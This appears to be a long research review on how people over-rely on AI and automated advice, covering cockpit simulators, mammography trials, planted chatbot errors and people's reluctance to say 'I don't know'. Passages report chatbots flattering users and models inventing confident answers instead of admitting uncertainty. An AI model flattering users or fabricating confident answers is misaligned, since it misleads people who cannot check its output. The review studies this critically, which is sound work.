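The reply describes AI favourably, which could make people think better of the advice that follows, since participants in Pataranutaporn and colleagues' experiment readily believed a favourable description. But that description came from researchers and concerned the chatbot's motives. People might discount a chatbot's praise of AI as they would a salesman's praise of a car. Or, if they regard the chatbot as objective, they might give its praise extra weight, as people did with chatbots' verdicts on personal disputes.

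An answer that encourages people to bring their feelings to a chatbot may increase reliance more than a friendly tone does, even if its own tone is neutral. In the British trial, discussing emotional topics increased reported reliance by 8.6 points, about three times the effect of a friendly manner. This assumes that such an answer would lead people to have more emotional conversations, which the trial did not show. The trial also somewhat exaggerates the difference, because it compared emotional conversations with debates about UK policy, which give people little advice to act on.

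The effects of agreement would depend on who is asking. An enthusiastic answer confirms the view of someone already keen to use AI, and the experiments on disputes suggest that they would become more certain and like the chatbot more. The same answer would contradict a sceptic's view. Many people who ask what AI is for probably have no firm view, and the experiments provide little evidence about them.

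The constructed reply also expresses no doubt. Adding "I'm not sure this would help you" might make people more careful, judging by the results for first-person hedges. However, those hedges were about medical facts, which people could look up, unlike whether AI would improve their life. Even people who saw first-person hedges still gave the AI's answer about three quarters of the time.

Newer models have replaced all the models in these experiments, from GPT-3 and the 2023 version of Copilot to Llama 3.1, GPT-4o and GPT-5. Figures for how often models flatter users or act like friends are most likely to be out of date, because developers can change that behaviour through retraining. Findings about how a particular kind of reply affects people may stay accurate for longer, though people's reactions could change as they get used to chatbots. Better models might strengthen some effects. Descriptions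 of the mental health chatbot made more difference when it ran on GPT-3 than on ELIZA, perhaps because it is easier to believe that a fluent chatbot cares.

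## Automation bias in professional decisions

Automation bias leads people who work with automated systems to make two kinds of error. In a *commission error*, someone acts on a wrong prompt or recommendation without checking it, or despite evidence against it, as when a radiologist orders more tests only because software marked a harmless shadow. In an *omission error*, someone misses a problem because the system did not flag it, as when a radiologist overlooks a tumour that the software left unmarked. The woman whose chatbot did not mention the penalty for repaying her loan early would also make an omission error if she had the loan agreement on her desk and didn't open it.

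Researchers can test overreliance more strictly in professional work than in personal advice, because they usually know the right answer and the people they test often have the training and information to reach it on their own.

### Errors in simulated cockpits

Much of the early research concerned aviation. In *Automation Bias* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1998), pilots who were accustomed to highly automated cockpits flew simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed. They missed about 55 per cent of the failures, although their displays showed what had gone wrong. The simulator also gave a false warning of an engine fire. Every pilot who received it shut the engine down, yet in interviews they said such a warning would not be enough reason to do so. Some also remembered other signs of fire that had never appeared.

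Pilots can miss things without automation too. *Automation*, a report Skitka wrote for NASA in the late 1990s, compared students with and without an automated aid to find out how much the aid contributes to such errors. The 80 participants used a joystick to keep a moving target centred while watching four gauges and a map. Over eight sessions, they had to press a button in response to 100 events, such as a gauge entering its red zone. Half of the students had an aid that announced events and told them what to do. It failed to announce six events and gave wrong instructions on another six. The students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right.

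| Average number of correct responses | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 events that the aid handled correctly | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 6 events that the aid did not announce | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| 6 events on which the aid was wrong | 2.1 | 6.0 |
| All 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Students with the aid missed 2.4 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.2 for those without it. They also followed 3.9 of the six wrong instructions, and almost a quarter of them followed all six. But they did better overall, because the aid helped them with the other 88 events. Whether an aid improves decisions depends on this balance:

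net effect = (share of cases the aid gets right × gain per case) − (share it gets wrong × loss per case)

Here the aid added about 0.13 correct responses for each event it got right and removed about 0.52 for each event it got wrong. If those rates stayed the same, the aid would stop being useful once it failed on roughly 20 per cent of events. In practice, people might notice so many failures and check more.

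The students followed the aid even though they thought it could be wrong. They estimated that it was right about 82 per cent of the time, when the true figure was 94 per cent. Those who felt the aid let them hand over responsibility made more commission errors (correlation of 0.66). In another experiment, Skitka had students work alone or in pairs. Working with a partner didn't reduce omission errors, and neither did telling students they must verify the aid's instructions.

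### Attention and complacency

*Complacency* means failing to monitor an automated system closely enough because one assumes it is working. Researchers studied complacency mainly in people supervising machines and automation bias mainly in people receiving recommendations. *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, 2010) argues that the two overlap and that attention is central to both.

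In their account, a person with several things to do at once gives more attention to the other tasks because the automation usually works. When nothing goes wrong, the next check seems less necessary, and the person gets into the habit of not checking. When the automation does fail, the person may not look at the information that would reveal the failure, or may look at it without taking it in. Noticing a failure lowers the person's trust and makes them more careful, but trust gradually recovers.

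This account directly explains omission errors, as well as commission errors in which people never look for evidence against a recommendation. It also fits evidence that complacency is most common when people have manual tasks alongside the automated one, and that experts are susceptible too. Skitka's experiment fits it less well. If students with the aid had moved their attention from the gauges to the joystick task, they should have become better at that task, but they did not reliably do so. They also did not find the work easier than the students without the aid did. They may have made less effort to watch the gauges.

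Automation bias causes fewer errors outside the simulator, at least on average. Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2012) reviewed 74 studies of automation bias, many of them in healthcare. Combining results from studies of clinical decision support, they found that wrong advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26 per cent. If doctors working alone got 20 per cent of difficult cases wrong, they would get about 25 per cent wrong when given wrong advice. Skitka's students, by comparison, missed over 13 times as many events when they had an aid that failed to announce them. Goddard's team also found more automation bias when people were under time pressure or had heavy workloads or complex tasks.

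A person who supervises automation needs skill as well as attention. Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) describes how automating industrial plants can erode that skill. Designers automate a job because they consider people unreliable, but still expect a person to step in when the system fails. People maintain the skills needed to step in by doing the job, which the automation now does for them. They also tend to have to step in when conditions are unusual, which takes more skill than the original job required. The same argument applies to any work in which a person mostly approves what a machine has done. Loss of skill is also one way that repeated use of chatbots could lead to dependence.

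### Correcting an AI's suggestions

Much work with current AI consists of reviewing its suggestions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* illustrates automation bias with an experiment in which 2,784 people did this kind of work. It reports that they corrected fewer wrong suggestions when corrections took more effort or when they viewed AI more favourably, but the experiment's results are more complicated than this summary.

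In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked American online workers to check greenhouse gas emissions figures against tables in company reports. Each screen showed a table and a statement such as "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI." Participants marked the figure correct or incorrect. The researchers wrote the suggestions themselves instead of using an AI, and modelled the errors on mistakes that language models had made. Everyone saw the same ten tables. The results come from the last seven, four of which had wrong suggestions.

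The researchers randomly assigned some participants to type in the correct figure whenever they marked one as incorrect. This requirement made people reject fewer of the AI's suggestions. They let more errors through, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* says, but they also rejected fewer correct suggestions. Overall, they were correct 68 per cent of the time, compared with 66 per cent for the other participants, and this difference disappeared when the researchers accounted for participants' characteristics.

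People who viewed AI more favourably let more errors through and were less accurate. This result is less certain because only 1,230 participants had completed a survey of their attitudes a week earlier. The researchers also could not assign attitudes at random, so sceptics may have differed in other ways, such as being more careful with figures.

Many of the missed errors probably had little to do with deference to AI. Participants caught 82 per cent of mistyped figures and about 77 per cent of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31 per cent of errors that required an understanding of the accounting rules to spot. Only 21 per cent accepted a correct suggestion in one difficult table. Someone who doesn't understand the rules may get these tables wrong with or without a suggestion. Beck and colleagues had no group that worked without suggestions, so they could not measure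 how many errors the suggestions caused.

### Doctors who receive wrong advice

Experts should be better placed to notice mistakes in their own field. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan, who had all completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six patients from written descriptions. They could use their usual resources and, if they chose, recommendations from GPT-4o. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70 per cent of the doctors in each of the trial's two groups consulted the recommendations.

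For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six patients. Three other doctors, who didn't know which recommendations each participant had received, scored the diagnoses and the reasoning behind them. Doctors with error-free recommendations averaged 84.9 per cent, and those with planted errors averaged 73.3 per cent. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points, with an uncertainty range of about 8 to 20. If both groups did equally well on the three cases without errors, the planted errors lowered scores on the other three by an average of about 28 points.

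Every doctor in the Pakistan trial had access to AI, so the trial compared doctors given good advice with doctors given flawed advice. The gap between them could partly reflect help that the second group missed, rather than harm from the errors. Some evidence suggests that good advice helps little. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave some doctors access to GPT-4 and others only conventional resources. The median score was 76 per cent with GPT-4 and 74 per cent without it, a difference that could be due to chance. If error-free advice helped the doctors in Pakistan as little, the planted errors caused most of the gap. But the doctors in Pakistan had more training in using AI and may have benefited more from it.

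Wrong advice had a much larger effect in an experiment on mammograms (breast X-rays). In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious an image looks. For each one, they saw a suggested rating that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

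| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made little difference when the suggestions were right, but more experienced radiologists were somewhat less likely to be misled by wrong ones. The least experienced were especially likely to follow suggestions that overstated how suspicious an image was. Such commission errors can send healthy women for further tests.

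These figures don't show how well the radiologists would have read the same images alone, and some of the images with wrong suggestions may have been harder to read. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, also cautions that the AI was simulated, so the results may not carry over to a real product in daily use.

Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, tested a real product. Ten readers from the British breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms alone. Six weeks later they read them again with an AI tool that marked suspicious areas. The researchers had chosen many images that the AI got wrong, including 14 cancers it missed. Readers found a median of 71 per cent of these cancers without the AI and 39 per cent with it. They were making omission errors in their usual kind of work.

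The readers didn't make more commission errors with the AI, though. On 14 images where the AI had marked something in a woman without cancer, they correctly judged 21 per cent to be clear when they read alone and 39 per cent with the AI. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes one such image, on which the AI had placed three marks, with suspicion scores of 35, 35 and 10 out of 100. Six of the ten readers wanted to call the woman back when they read the image alone, but only two did with the AI. The low scores may have reassured them.

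Both results could also have another explanation. Everyone read the images with AI second, and if they had become less willing to call women back by then, for any reason, they would have found fewer cancers and raised fewer false alarms. But a general reluctance would also make them miss more of the cancers that the AI had marked, whereas automation bias would not.

Taib and colleagues also tracked the readers' eyes. On the cancers that the AI missed, readers' gaze settled on 0.44 points per second with the AI and 0.47 without it. Pesapane, in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, uses the eye-tracking results to explain the missed cancers. But the difference is about one fewer look every half minute, which seems too small to account for a fall from 71 to 39 per cent. Some readers may have looked at the tumour and dismissed it because the AI had not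 marked it. Parasuraman and Manzey's account allows for this, since it includes people who look at the right information without taking it in.

### Experts doing their real work

Automation bias may be weaker when people do their own jobs than when they do a researcher's task. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. Five of the nine recruited workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid online tasks, and gave them tasks they had no stake in or knowledge of, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Such workers earn more by finishing quickly. In seven studies, experts did tasks that matched their real work. Four of these found no automation bias, and the other three found much weaker evidence of it.

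The survey suggests that many participants had no reason to review the AI's recommendations properly. That would make their acceptance a sensible way to save time rather than a bias. This explanation fits Beck and colleagues' experiment less well, since a bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants made no difference. However, the bonus was only 75 pence, and the tables may have been too hard for effort to help.

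The mammography experiments show that expertise and a familiar task don't always prevent automation bias. But the radiologists knew they were taking part in research, and no patient depended on their answers. They also saw far more AI errors than they would at work. The frequent errors could have made them more suspicious of the AI, in which case the experiments understate the problem, or could have given them more opportunities to go wrong.

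*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* tested for automation bias in real consultations, using a chatbot that helped prepare patients' cases before they saw a specialist. A classifier did little better than chance at distinguishing the notes of doctors who had received this help from the notes of those who had not. Diagnoses, test orders and treatment plans didn't differ significantly either. The researchers conclude that doctors were not directly adopting the chatbot's output. The results don't fully support that conclusion, because if the output usually matched the doctors' own judgment, their notes would look much the same even if they copied it. A few wrong diagnoses among many right ones would also be hard to detect this way.

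### When people reject good advice

People can also trust automated advice too little. *Algorithm aversion* is a reluctance to use an algorithm even when it performs better than a person. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey asked people to make forecasts, such as predicting how well business students would do from their applications. Some participants first saw how a statistical model performed. All participants then chose whether their pay would depend on the model's forecasts or on a person's, usually their own. Those who had seen the model make mistakes were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it do better than the person. They lost confidence in the model more readily than in a human who made similar mistakes.

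Logg, Minson and Moore found the opposite tendency in *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019). In one of their experiments, people guessed someone's weight from a photograph, received advice and guessed again. Everyone received the same advice, but some believed it came from an algorithm and others believed it came from people. Those who believed it came from an algorithm gave it an average weight of 0.45 in their second guesses, compared with 0.30 for those who believed it came from people.

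These results are compatible. Logg's participants compared an algorithm with other people and had not seen it fail, whereas Dietvorst's usually compared it with themselves and had often seen it fail. When Logg and colleagues made people choose between an algorithm's estimate and their own, the preference for the algorithm weakened. National security professionals who made forecasts for a living gave algorithms less weight than lay people did, which made them less accurate. Medical Economics, a trade magazine for doctors, likewise reports that about 75 per cent of studies on the subject find algorithm aversion and that it is strongest among highly trained experts.

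Seeing an AI make mistakes doesn't always make people less willing to rely on it. Beck and colleagues made the first three suggestions all correct for some participants and all incorrect for others, and this had no meaningful effect on how people judged the next seven. This may be partly because participants could check each suggestion against a table on the same screen, so they didn't have to decide whether to trust the AI in general. Dietvorst's participants had to choose a forecaster before knowing the outcomes, so past performance was the best evidence they had.

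An expert can be averse to AI and still show automation bias. In Goh and colleagues' trial, GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than doctors with conventional resources, yet doctors who could consult it barely improved. They must have failed to obtain or accept many of its good answers. The doctors in Pakistan did worse when they received bad answers from the AI. A doctor who ignores half of an AI's recommendations without being able to tell which are wrong will reject some good advice and follow some bad advice.

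### How AI can mislead radiologists and still find more cancers

The experiments on wrong advice measure only what happens when AI fails. A randomised trial in Sweden measured the combined result of AI's successes and failures. Gommers and colleagues reported the full results in *The Lancet* in January 2026. About 106,000 women attending breast screening had their mammograms read either by two radiologists, as is standard, or with AI support. The software scored each mammogram for risk and marked suspicious areas. Two radiologists read the mammograms with the highest scores, and one read the rest.

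Screening with AI detected 80.5 per cent of cancers, compared with 73.8 per cent without it, and did not cause more false alarms. Interim results had shown that radiologists had to do 44 per cent fewer readings with AI.

The trial also provides a check on omission errors. If radiologists had overlooked many tumours because the AI left them unmarked, more women should have received a cancer diagnosis between screenings. There were 1.55 such cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. The 12 per cent reduction could be due to chance, but the trial showed no sign of the increase that widespread automation bias would cause. Because AI also determined how many radiologists read each image, the trial can't show how much of the benefit came from better decisions by individual radiologists.

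The Swedish result is compatible with Taib and colleagues' finding that readers detected 32 percentage points fewer of the cancers that their AI missed. If an AI misses 10 per cent of cancers, a 32-point loss on those cancers lowers overall detection by 0.10 × 32 = 3.2 points. Readers would only need to find 3.6 points more of the other 90 per cent to offset this. In Taib's test, the AI missed 14 of the 40 cancers, or 35 per cent, because the researchers had selected cases it got wrong. The overall loss would be 11.2 points, and readers would have to gain more than 17 points on the other cancers to offset it.

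In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), radiologists detected breast cancer more accurately with AI. They spent more time looking at suspicious areas and less on the rest of the breast. This change in attention could make the search more efficient when the AI marks the tumour, but also make radiologists more likely to miss a tumour somewhere else.

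Less specialised radiologists may have the most to gain from AI. *Mammography Study Suggests AI Can Bolster the Ability of General Radiologists* (Hall, 2026) reports on a study of 60 general radiologists and 35 breast specialists. With AI, the general radiologists' cancer detection rate rose to about the specialists' level. Goddard and colleagues found that inexperienced users tend to benefit most from automated advice but are also more prone to automation bias. In Dratsch's experiment, the least experienced radiologists were the worst at resisting wrong suggestions.

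Software that performs well on its own may not improve results when professionals use it. Pesapane recounts how American hospitals widely adopted an earlier generation of software, computer-aided detection for mammograms, which regulators approved and insurers paid for. Years later, studies of hundreds of thousands of women failed to find the expected benefit. He attributes this partly to how radiologists read images alongside the software, which tests of the software alone could not have revealed.

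## Why people accept wrong answers from chatbots

The pilots and radiologists who followed faulty automation had instruments or images that could have shown them the mistake, but someone who asks a chatbot a question often has nothing to check the answer against. In experiments where researchers made a chatbot give wrong answers, people who consulted it accepted most of them, probably because wrong answers look just like right ones.

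### What a chatbot adds to older decision aids

Older decision aids each do one job. A cockpit warning reports an engine fire, and mammography software marks part of an image. A chatbot answers questions on any subject, so users have a hard time learning where it tends to go wrong. A radiologist who uses the same software for years might notice that it often marks harmless scars. Someone who asks a chatbot about a rash on Monday, a lease on Tuesday and a recipe on Wednesday gets little practice at judging its answers on each subject.

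A chatbot also usually gives one answer, while a search engine gives a list. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, suggest that this removes a useful obstacle, because a list may reveal that sources disagree. If one website says a tenant must give one month's notice and another says two, the reader has a reason to look further that a chatbot's single answer of "one month" would not provide.

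Chatbots usually explain their answers, and the explanation for a wrong answer can be as fluent as the explanation for a right one. According to Engadget's *Advanced AI chatbots are less likely to admit they don't have all the answers*, volunteers who rated the accuracy of chatbots' answers typically mistook between 10 and 40 per cent of the wrong ones for right ones. Those chatbots are now out of date, but people busy with a real problem might miss more errors than volunteers whose only job was to look for them.

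### Wrong answers to trick questions

Shaw and Nave's participants followed wrong advice almost as often as right advice. The study used seven puzzles from the Cognitive Reflection Test, each of which has an answer that comes to mind quickly and is wrong. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

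The researchers built GPT-4o into the survey and gave it hidden instructions for each puzzle. The instructions made it give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random, with a short explanation. Participants could ask it anything or ignore it, and could enter whatever answer they liked.

Of the 359 people in the first experiment, 238 had the chatbot and 121 worked alone. Those with the chatbot consulted it on just over half of the puzzles. When they consulted it, they followed right advice 92.7 per cent of the time and wrong advice 79.8 per cent of the time. People consulted the chatbot on 52.8 per cent of the puzzles where it was set up to be wrong, so they accepted a wrong answer on 42 per cent of all such puzzles (0.528 × 0.798). People who choose to consult a chatbot may trust AI more than others do, so the rates at which they followed its advice may not apply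 to everyone.

The accuracy results avoid this problem because they include every puzzle, whether or not people consulted the chatbot. People working alone solved 45.8 per cent of the puzzles. Those with the chatbot solved 71.0 per cent when its answers were right and 31.5 per cent when they were wrong.

Wrong answers therefore lowered accuracy by 14.3 percentage points, less than the rate at which people followed them might suggest. If the chatbot affected only the puzzles on which people consulted it, its errors lowered accuracy on those by about 27 points (14.3 / 0.528). By this rough estimate, only about a third of the wrong answers people accepted replaced a right one. In the other cases people would have been wrong anyway, probably often with the same answer, because the researchers had planted the mistake people make most readily.

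The chatbot also made people more confident, even though about half of its answers were wrong. People who had it rated their confidence at 77.0 out of 100 on average, compared with 65.3 for people working alone. Those who saw more wrong answers were not significantly less confident.

Shaw and Nave call this behaviour *cognitive surrender*, meaning that people adopt an AI's answer with little scrutiny. They distinguish it from *cognitive offloading*, in which people hand over part of a task but keep thinking, as they might with a calculator. Their analysis counts every accepted wrong answer as surrender. But someone who had thought about the bat puzzle and wrongly arrived at 10 cents could take the same answer from the chatbot as confirmation. The researchers didn't record what people believed before consulting the chatbot, so the experiment can't show how many stopped thinking.

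People who scored higher on a short intelligence test followed wrong advice less often. They may have examined the advice more carefully, or they may have been less likely to make the tempting mistake themselves, so this difference doesn't settle why people accept wrong answers either.

### Time pressure, payment and feedback

In Shaw and Nave's second experiment, with 485 people, time pressure didn't make people accept more wrong answers. When people with only 30 seconds per puzzle consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, they followed it 72.3 per cent of the time, compared with 74.6 per cent for people without a time limit.

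However, rejecting a wrong answer helped them less, because a person also needs time to find a better one. In the three experiments combined, people under time pressure rejected the chatbot's wrong answer and solved the puzzle in only 6.2 per cent of the cases where they had consulted it. In another 13.8 per cent, they rejected its answer but still got the puzzle wrong, perhaps partly because running out of time counted as a wrong answer.

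The third experiment tested payment and feedback together on 450 people. One group received 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer, and learned after each puzzle whether they had been right. This group rejected 42.3 per cent of the wrong answers they saw, compared with 20.0 per cent in the other group. They also followed right answers slightly more often, so they had become better at telling right answers from wrong ones and not just more suspicious.

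The group given payment and feedback still accepted more than half of the wrong answers. They solved 64.2 per cent of the puzzles without a chatbot but only 45.5 per cent when the chatbot was wrong, a drop of 18.7 percentage points. The drop was 11.7 points in the group without payment or feedback. Trying harder made people more accurate overall, so there were more puzzles they would have solved alone but could get wrong by accepting the chatbot's answer.

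### Fewer people say "I don't know"

A person who doubts a chatbot's answer can also decline to answer the question. Marcoccia and colleagues tested how often people do this in five experiments with 3,132 participants. They asked participants six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Written sources rarely mention such details, so the model, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always made up an answer. Participants could leave a question blank or write that they didn't know.

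In one experiment with 310 people, those without AI declined to answer 44 per cent of the questions, while those who could consult it declined only 3 per cent. In another, the share of questions that unpaid participants declined fell from 35 to 1 per cent when the AI's answer appeared without their asking for it. Across the unpaid groups in the three largest experiments, people answered 27.5 per cent of questions correctly without AI and 9.2 per cent with it. Only one experiment measured confidence, which rose from 29.6 to 75.9 out of 100 among unpaid participants.

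The fall in accuracy shows that people didn't use the AI only for questions they would have left blank. If they had, they would have given at least as many right answers as people without it. Some must have given up an answer they knew or could have worked out.

Marcoccia and colleagues also paid some participants 10 cents for a right answer, took away 10 cents for a wrong one and paid nothing for "I don't know". If *p* is the chance of being right, answering is worthwhile when

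10*p* − 10(1 − *p*) > 0, or *p* > 0.5

The table shows the results for the paid participants in an experiment with 843 people. These participants were reminded of their payments at every question. The last two rows follow from the first two.

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 27% | 16% |
| "I don't know" or blank | 41% | 8% |
| Wrong answers | 32% | 76% |
| Average payment per question | −0.5 cents | −6 cents |

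Payment helped a little. Unpaid participants with AI answered 11 per cent of questions correctly and declined to answer only 2 per cent. Paid participants also consulted the AI less, on 4.5 of the six questions rather than 5.3. The improvement was smaller than in Shaw and Nave's experiment, where participants also received feedback. Feedback may matter more than money, although the tasks also differed, and people can't work out the colour of a uniform by thinking, as they can the answer to a puzzle.

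People with AI made bad bets without knowing it, because they believed the AI too readily. In the experiment that measured confidence, paid participants with AI reported an average confidence of 73.5, well above the break-even point of 50. If they had been right that often, they would have made money by answering.

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that this can't be sensible delegation because the AI was nearly always wrong, but the participants didn't know that. Three stronger models the researchers tried, including GPT-5.5, often answered most of the questions correctly, so someone used to such models might reasonably trust an AI over a vague memory of a film. It is harder to justify being so confident about a detail that few people would have written down.

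### What deliberately wrong advice measures

Experiments with planted errors measure how likely people are to accept an error when they see one. The harm in everyday use also depends on how often people see errors, what they would have done without the chatbot, and how serious the consequences of a mistake are.

Shaw and Nave's first experiment shows how far apart susceptibility and harm can be. Access to right answers raised accuracy by 25.2 points and access to wrong ones lowered it by 14.3. If people behaved the same way with a chatbot that is right a share *a* of the time, the overall effect would be

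change in accuracy = 25.2*a* − 14.3(1 − *a*)

The chatbot would raise people's accuracy on average if it were right more than 36 per cent of the time. If it were right 95 per cent of the time, their accuracy would rise by about 23 points, even though they would be just as likely to accept each wrong answer.

This calculation counts all mistakes as equally serious, which they are in a puzzle test. In everyday life, the harm from one wrong answer about a drug interaction can outweigh the benefit of hundreds of good recipes. Real errors are also more common on obscure or complicated questions, where users are least able to notice them.

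### When people can search the web

People can check a chatbot's answer with a search engine, but they have to decide to do it. In *The Decision to Verify*, 199 people answered six factual questions, each with four options. A chatbot's answer was already on the page, along with a button that opened a web search. The chatbot was right on three questions and wrong on three. A browser extension recorded which pages people visited.

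Whether people checked the chatbot's answers depended much more on the person than on the question. Eighty-two people visited ordinary websites for all six questions, and 63 never did. People who trusted chatbots more were less likely to visit them. People were no more likely to visit them when the chatbot was wrong, which suggests that they saw no sign of the error in its answer.

Visiting a larger number of ordinary websites didn't make people more accurate either. The choice of questions helps explain this, because the chatbot's wrong answers were the most common misleading answers in search results. One question was which non-primate animals were the first to recognise themselves in a mirror. The researchers' answer was bottlenose dolphins, from a 2001 study, but many sources name elephants because of a better-known 2006 study of Asian elephants. Someone who doubted the chatbot's answer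 of elephants could search the web and find it confirmed.

People who consulted other AI tools were more accurate overall, but they did no better on the questions where they used these tools more than usual. The kind of person who seeks another AI's answer may therefore be more accurate even without it.

For half of the comparison, some people used a neutral chatbot and others used a warm one, which began its answers with "Amazing question!" and used emojis. When the chatbot was wrong, the odds of choosing its answer were about twice as high with the warm version. Yet people with the warm chatbot didn't answer significantly fewer questions correctly. This is possible because each question had two other wrong options, so people who rejected the chatbot's wrong answer could still choose another wrong one. Warmth had no reliable effect on agreement when right and wrong answers were counted together,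 so the finding about wrong answers needs repeating.

The participants may not have been typical users, since most people left the study when asked to install the extension.

### Good reasons, no reasons and absurd reasons

People do reject some bad advice. In *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) gave 663 people in the UK everyday dilemmas between acting selfishly and helping someone else. In one, a person has agreed to sell an old laptop to an uncle for $200, then learns it could sell for $300 online. Participants gave their opinion before and after reading a chatbot's recommendation to take the selfish option.

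The chatbot gave its recommendation with sensible reasons, absurd reasons or no reasons. One absurd reason was that laptops can become sentient and might feel underappreciated at the lower price. In the version without reasons, the chatbot restated the dilemma so that its advice was about as long as in the other versions.

On a 100-point scale, advice without reasons moved people about 7 points towards the selfish option, while absurd reasons moved them about 7 points away from it. Sensible reasons were not significantly more persuasive than no reasons.

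Landes and colleagues conclude that people follow a recommendation unless something about its justification seems wrong. A chatbot's fluent reasons may therefore persuade people mainly because they raise no suspicion. Judging advice this way would protect people from absurd advice but not from most real errors. If a chatbot wrongly told the woman in the earlier example that she could repay her loan early without a penalty, its explanation would probably sound sensible.

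People don't always consider a chatbot's record, though it might be a better guide than any single explanation. In another experiment, Landes and colleagues first let people talk to a chatbot that gave either relevant or rambling, inappropriate advice. People rated the inappropriate one as much less trustworthy. But when it later gave sensible advice on a new dilemma, that advice changed their opinions as much as the same advice from the better chatbot.

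These were imagined dilemmas, and people may be harder to influence when they have something to lose. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* found that advice didn't change how much people donated when a possible £97 lottery prize was at stake. However, the researchers didn't instruct the chatbot to favour giving or keeping the money. It may have encouraged some people to give more and others to give less, which would cancel out on average.

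### Mistakes that begin in the conversation

In real conversations, users have to supply the information the chatbot needs, whereas in the experiments with planted errors it already had that information. Bean, Payne and colleagues studied this in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), with 1,298 people in the UK and ten medical scenarios. Participants had to identify what might be wrong and decide what to do. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while others used any source they liked.

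*The 60-Point Drop*, a blog post about the study, reports that the models identified relevant conditions in 94.9 per cent of cases on their own, but people using them did so in no more than 34.5 per cent. Bean and colleagues conclude that people would do better with online searches or their own judgment.

The researchers read 30 of the conversations to find out what went wrong. Nature Asia (2026) reports that people often gave the models incomplete or incorrect information, and that the models sometimes produced misleading or incorrect information.

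A man might tell a chatbot that he has a bad headache and leave out his stiff neck because he thinks it came from sleeping badly. A doctor would probably ask about his neck, but the chatbot suggests a migraine, which is a reasonable answer to what he wrote. He could check every statement in the reply and find nothing wrong, because the mistake comes from what he left out.

This study therefore measures more than how often people accept wrong answers. Some people may have received a correct suggestion and overlooked or rejected it. The three models are also now old, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing information. A high score on a medical exam wouldn't show that they are, because exam questions already contain the facts needed to answer them.

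### What better models change

Better models make fewer mistakes, but they also give people less reason to look for them. The number of errors that a user accepts is

accepted errors = number of answers × chance of error × share of errors the user misses

If a chatbot gets 20 per cent of 1,000 answers wrong and its user catches half of the errors, the user accepts 100 wrong answers. If the error rate falls to 12 per cent and the user stops checking, they accept 120. If it falls to 5 per cent, they accept 50 without checking. Greater accuracy can therefore make up for a complete loss of vigilance, but only if the improvement is large enough.

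People could reasonably check less as errors become rarer, because each check then prevents less harm on average. Research on automation bias also suggests that people get out of the habit of checking when nothing goes wrong. Marcoccia and colleagues note that their results can't show how often people would say "I don't know" if the AI were usually right.

The errors that remain may also be harder to catch. *The Decision to Verify* was originally going to use questions that chatbots had previously answered badly, but current models could answer most of them. Five of its six questions had to be written for the study, using conflicting sources and easily overlooked details. Similarly, the most difficult film question that Marcoccia and colleagues used was about the vehicle a character drives in the Italian comedy *Like a Cat on a Highway*. All three of the stronger models they tried failed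 on it, and few users would know the answer either.

As models improve, rejecting their answers also becomes more likely to lead to mistakes. If a chatbot gets 95 of 100 answers right, someone who accepts them all makes five mistakes, while someone who catches all five errors but replaces 10 per cent of the right answers with wrong ones makes nine or ten. In *The Decision to Verify*, people who thought a question was too hard for the chatbot were better at avoiding its wrong answers but more likely to reject its right ones. University of Milano-Bicocca's *AI gives us access to plenty of advice* describes two experiments in which 89 people made less use of other artificial advisers than they could have.

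A model could make its answers easier to check by indicating when it is uncertain, but more capable models don't necessarily do this. Among the older chatbots that Engadget describes, the more advanced ones were less likely to indicate that they didn't have an answer. In 2026, Marcoccia and colleagues still describe language models as notorious for rarely expressing uncertainty. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures factual knowledge with the AA-Omniscience index, which rewards right answers, penalises wrong ones and doesn't penalise declining to answer. Marcoccia and colleagues paid their participants on the same principle.

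This kind of scoring separates models that answer the same number of questions correctly but differ in how often they guess on the rest. Suppose two models each answer 80 of 100 questions correctly. On the other 20, the first guesses wrongly on 12 and responds "I don't know" to 8, while the second guesses wrongly on one and responds "I don't know" to 19. A user of the first model would get 92 answers, 12 of them wrong, with nothing to show which ones.

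## How repeated use can turn into dependence

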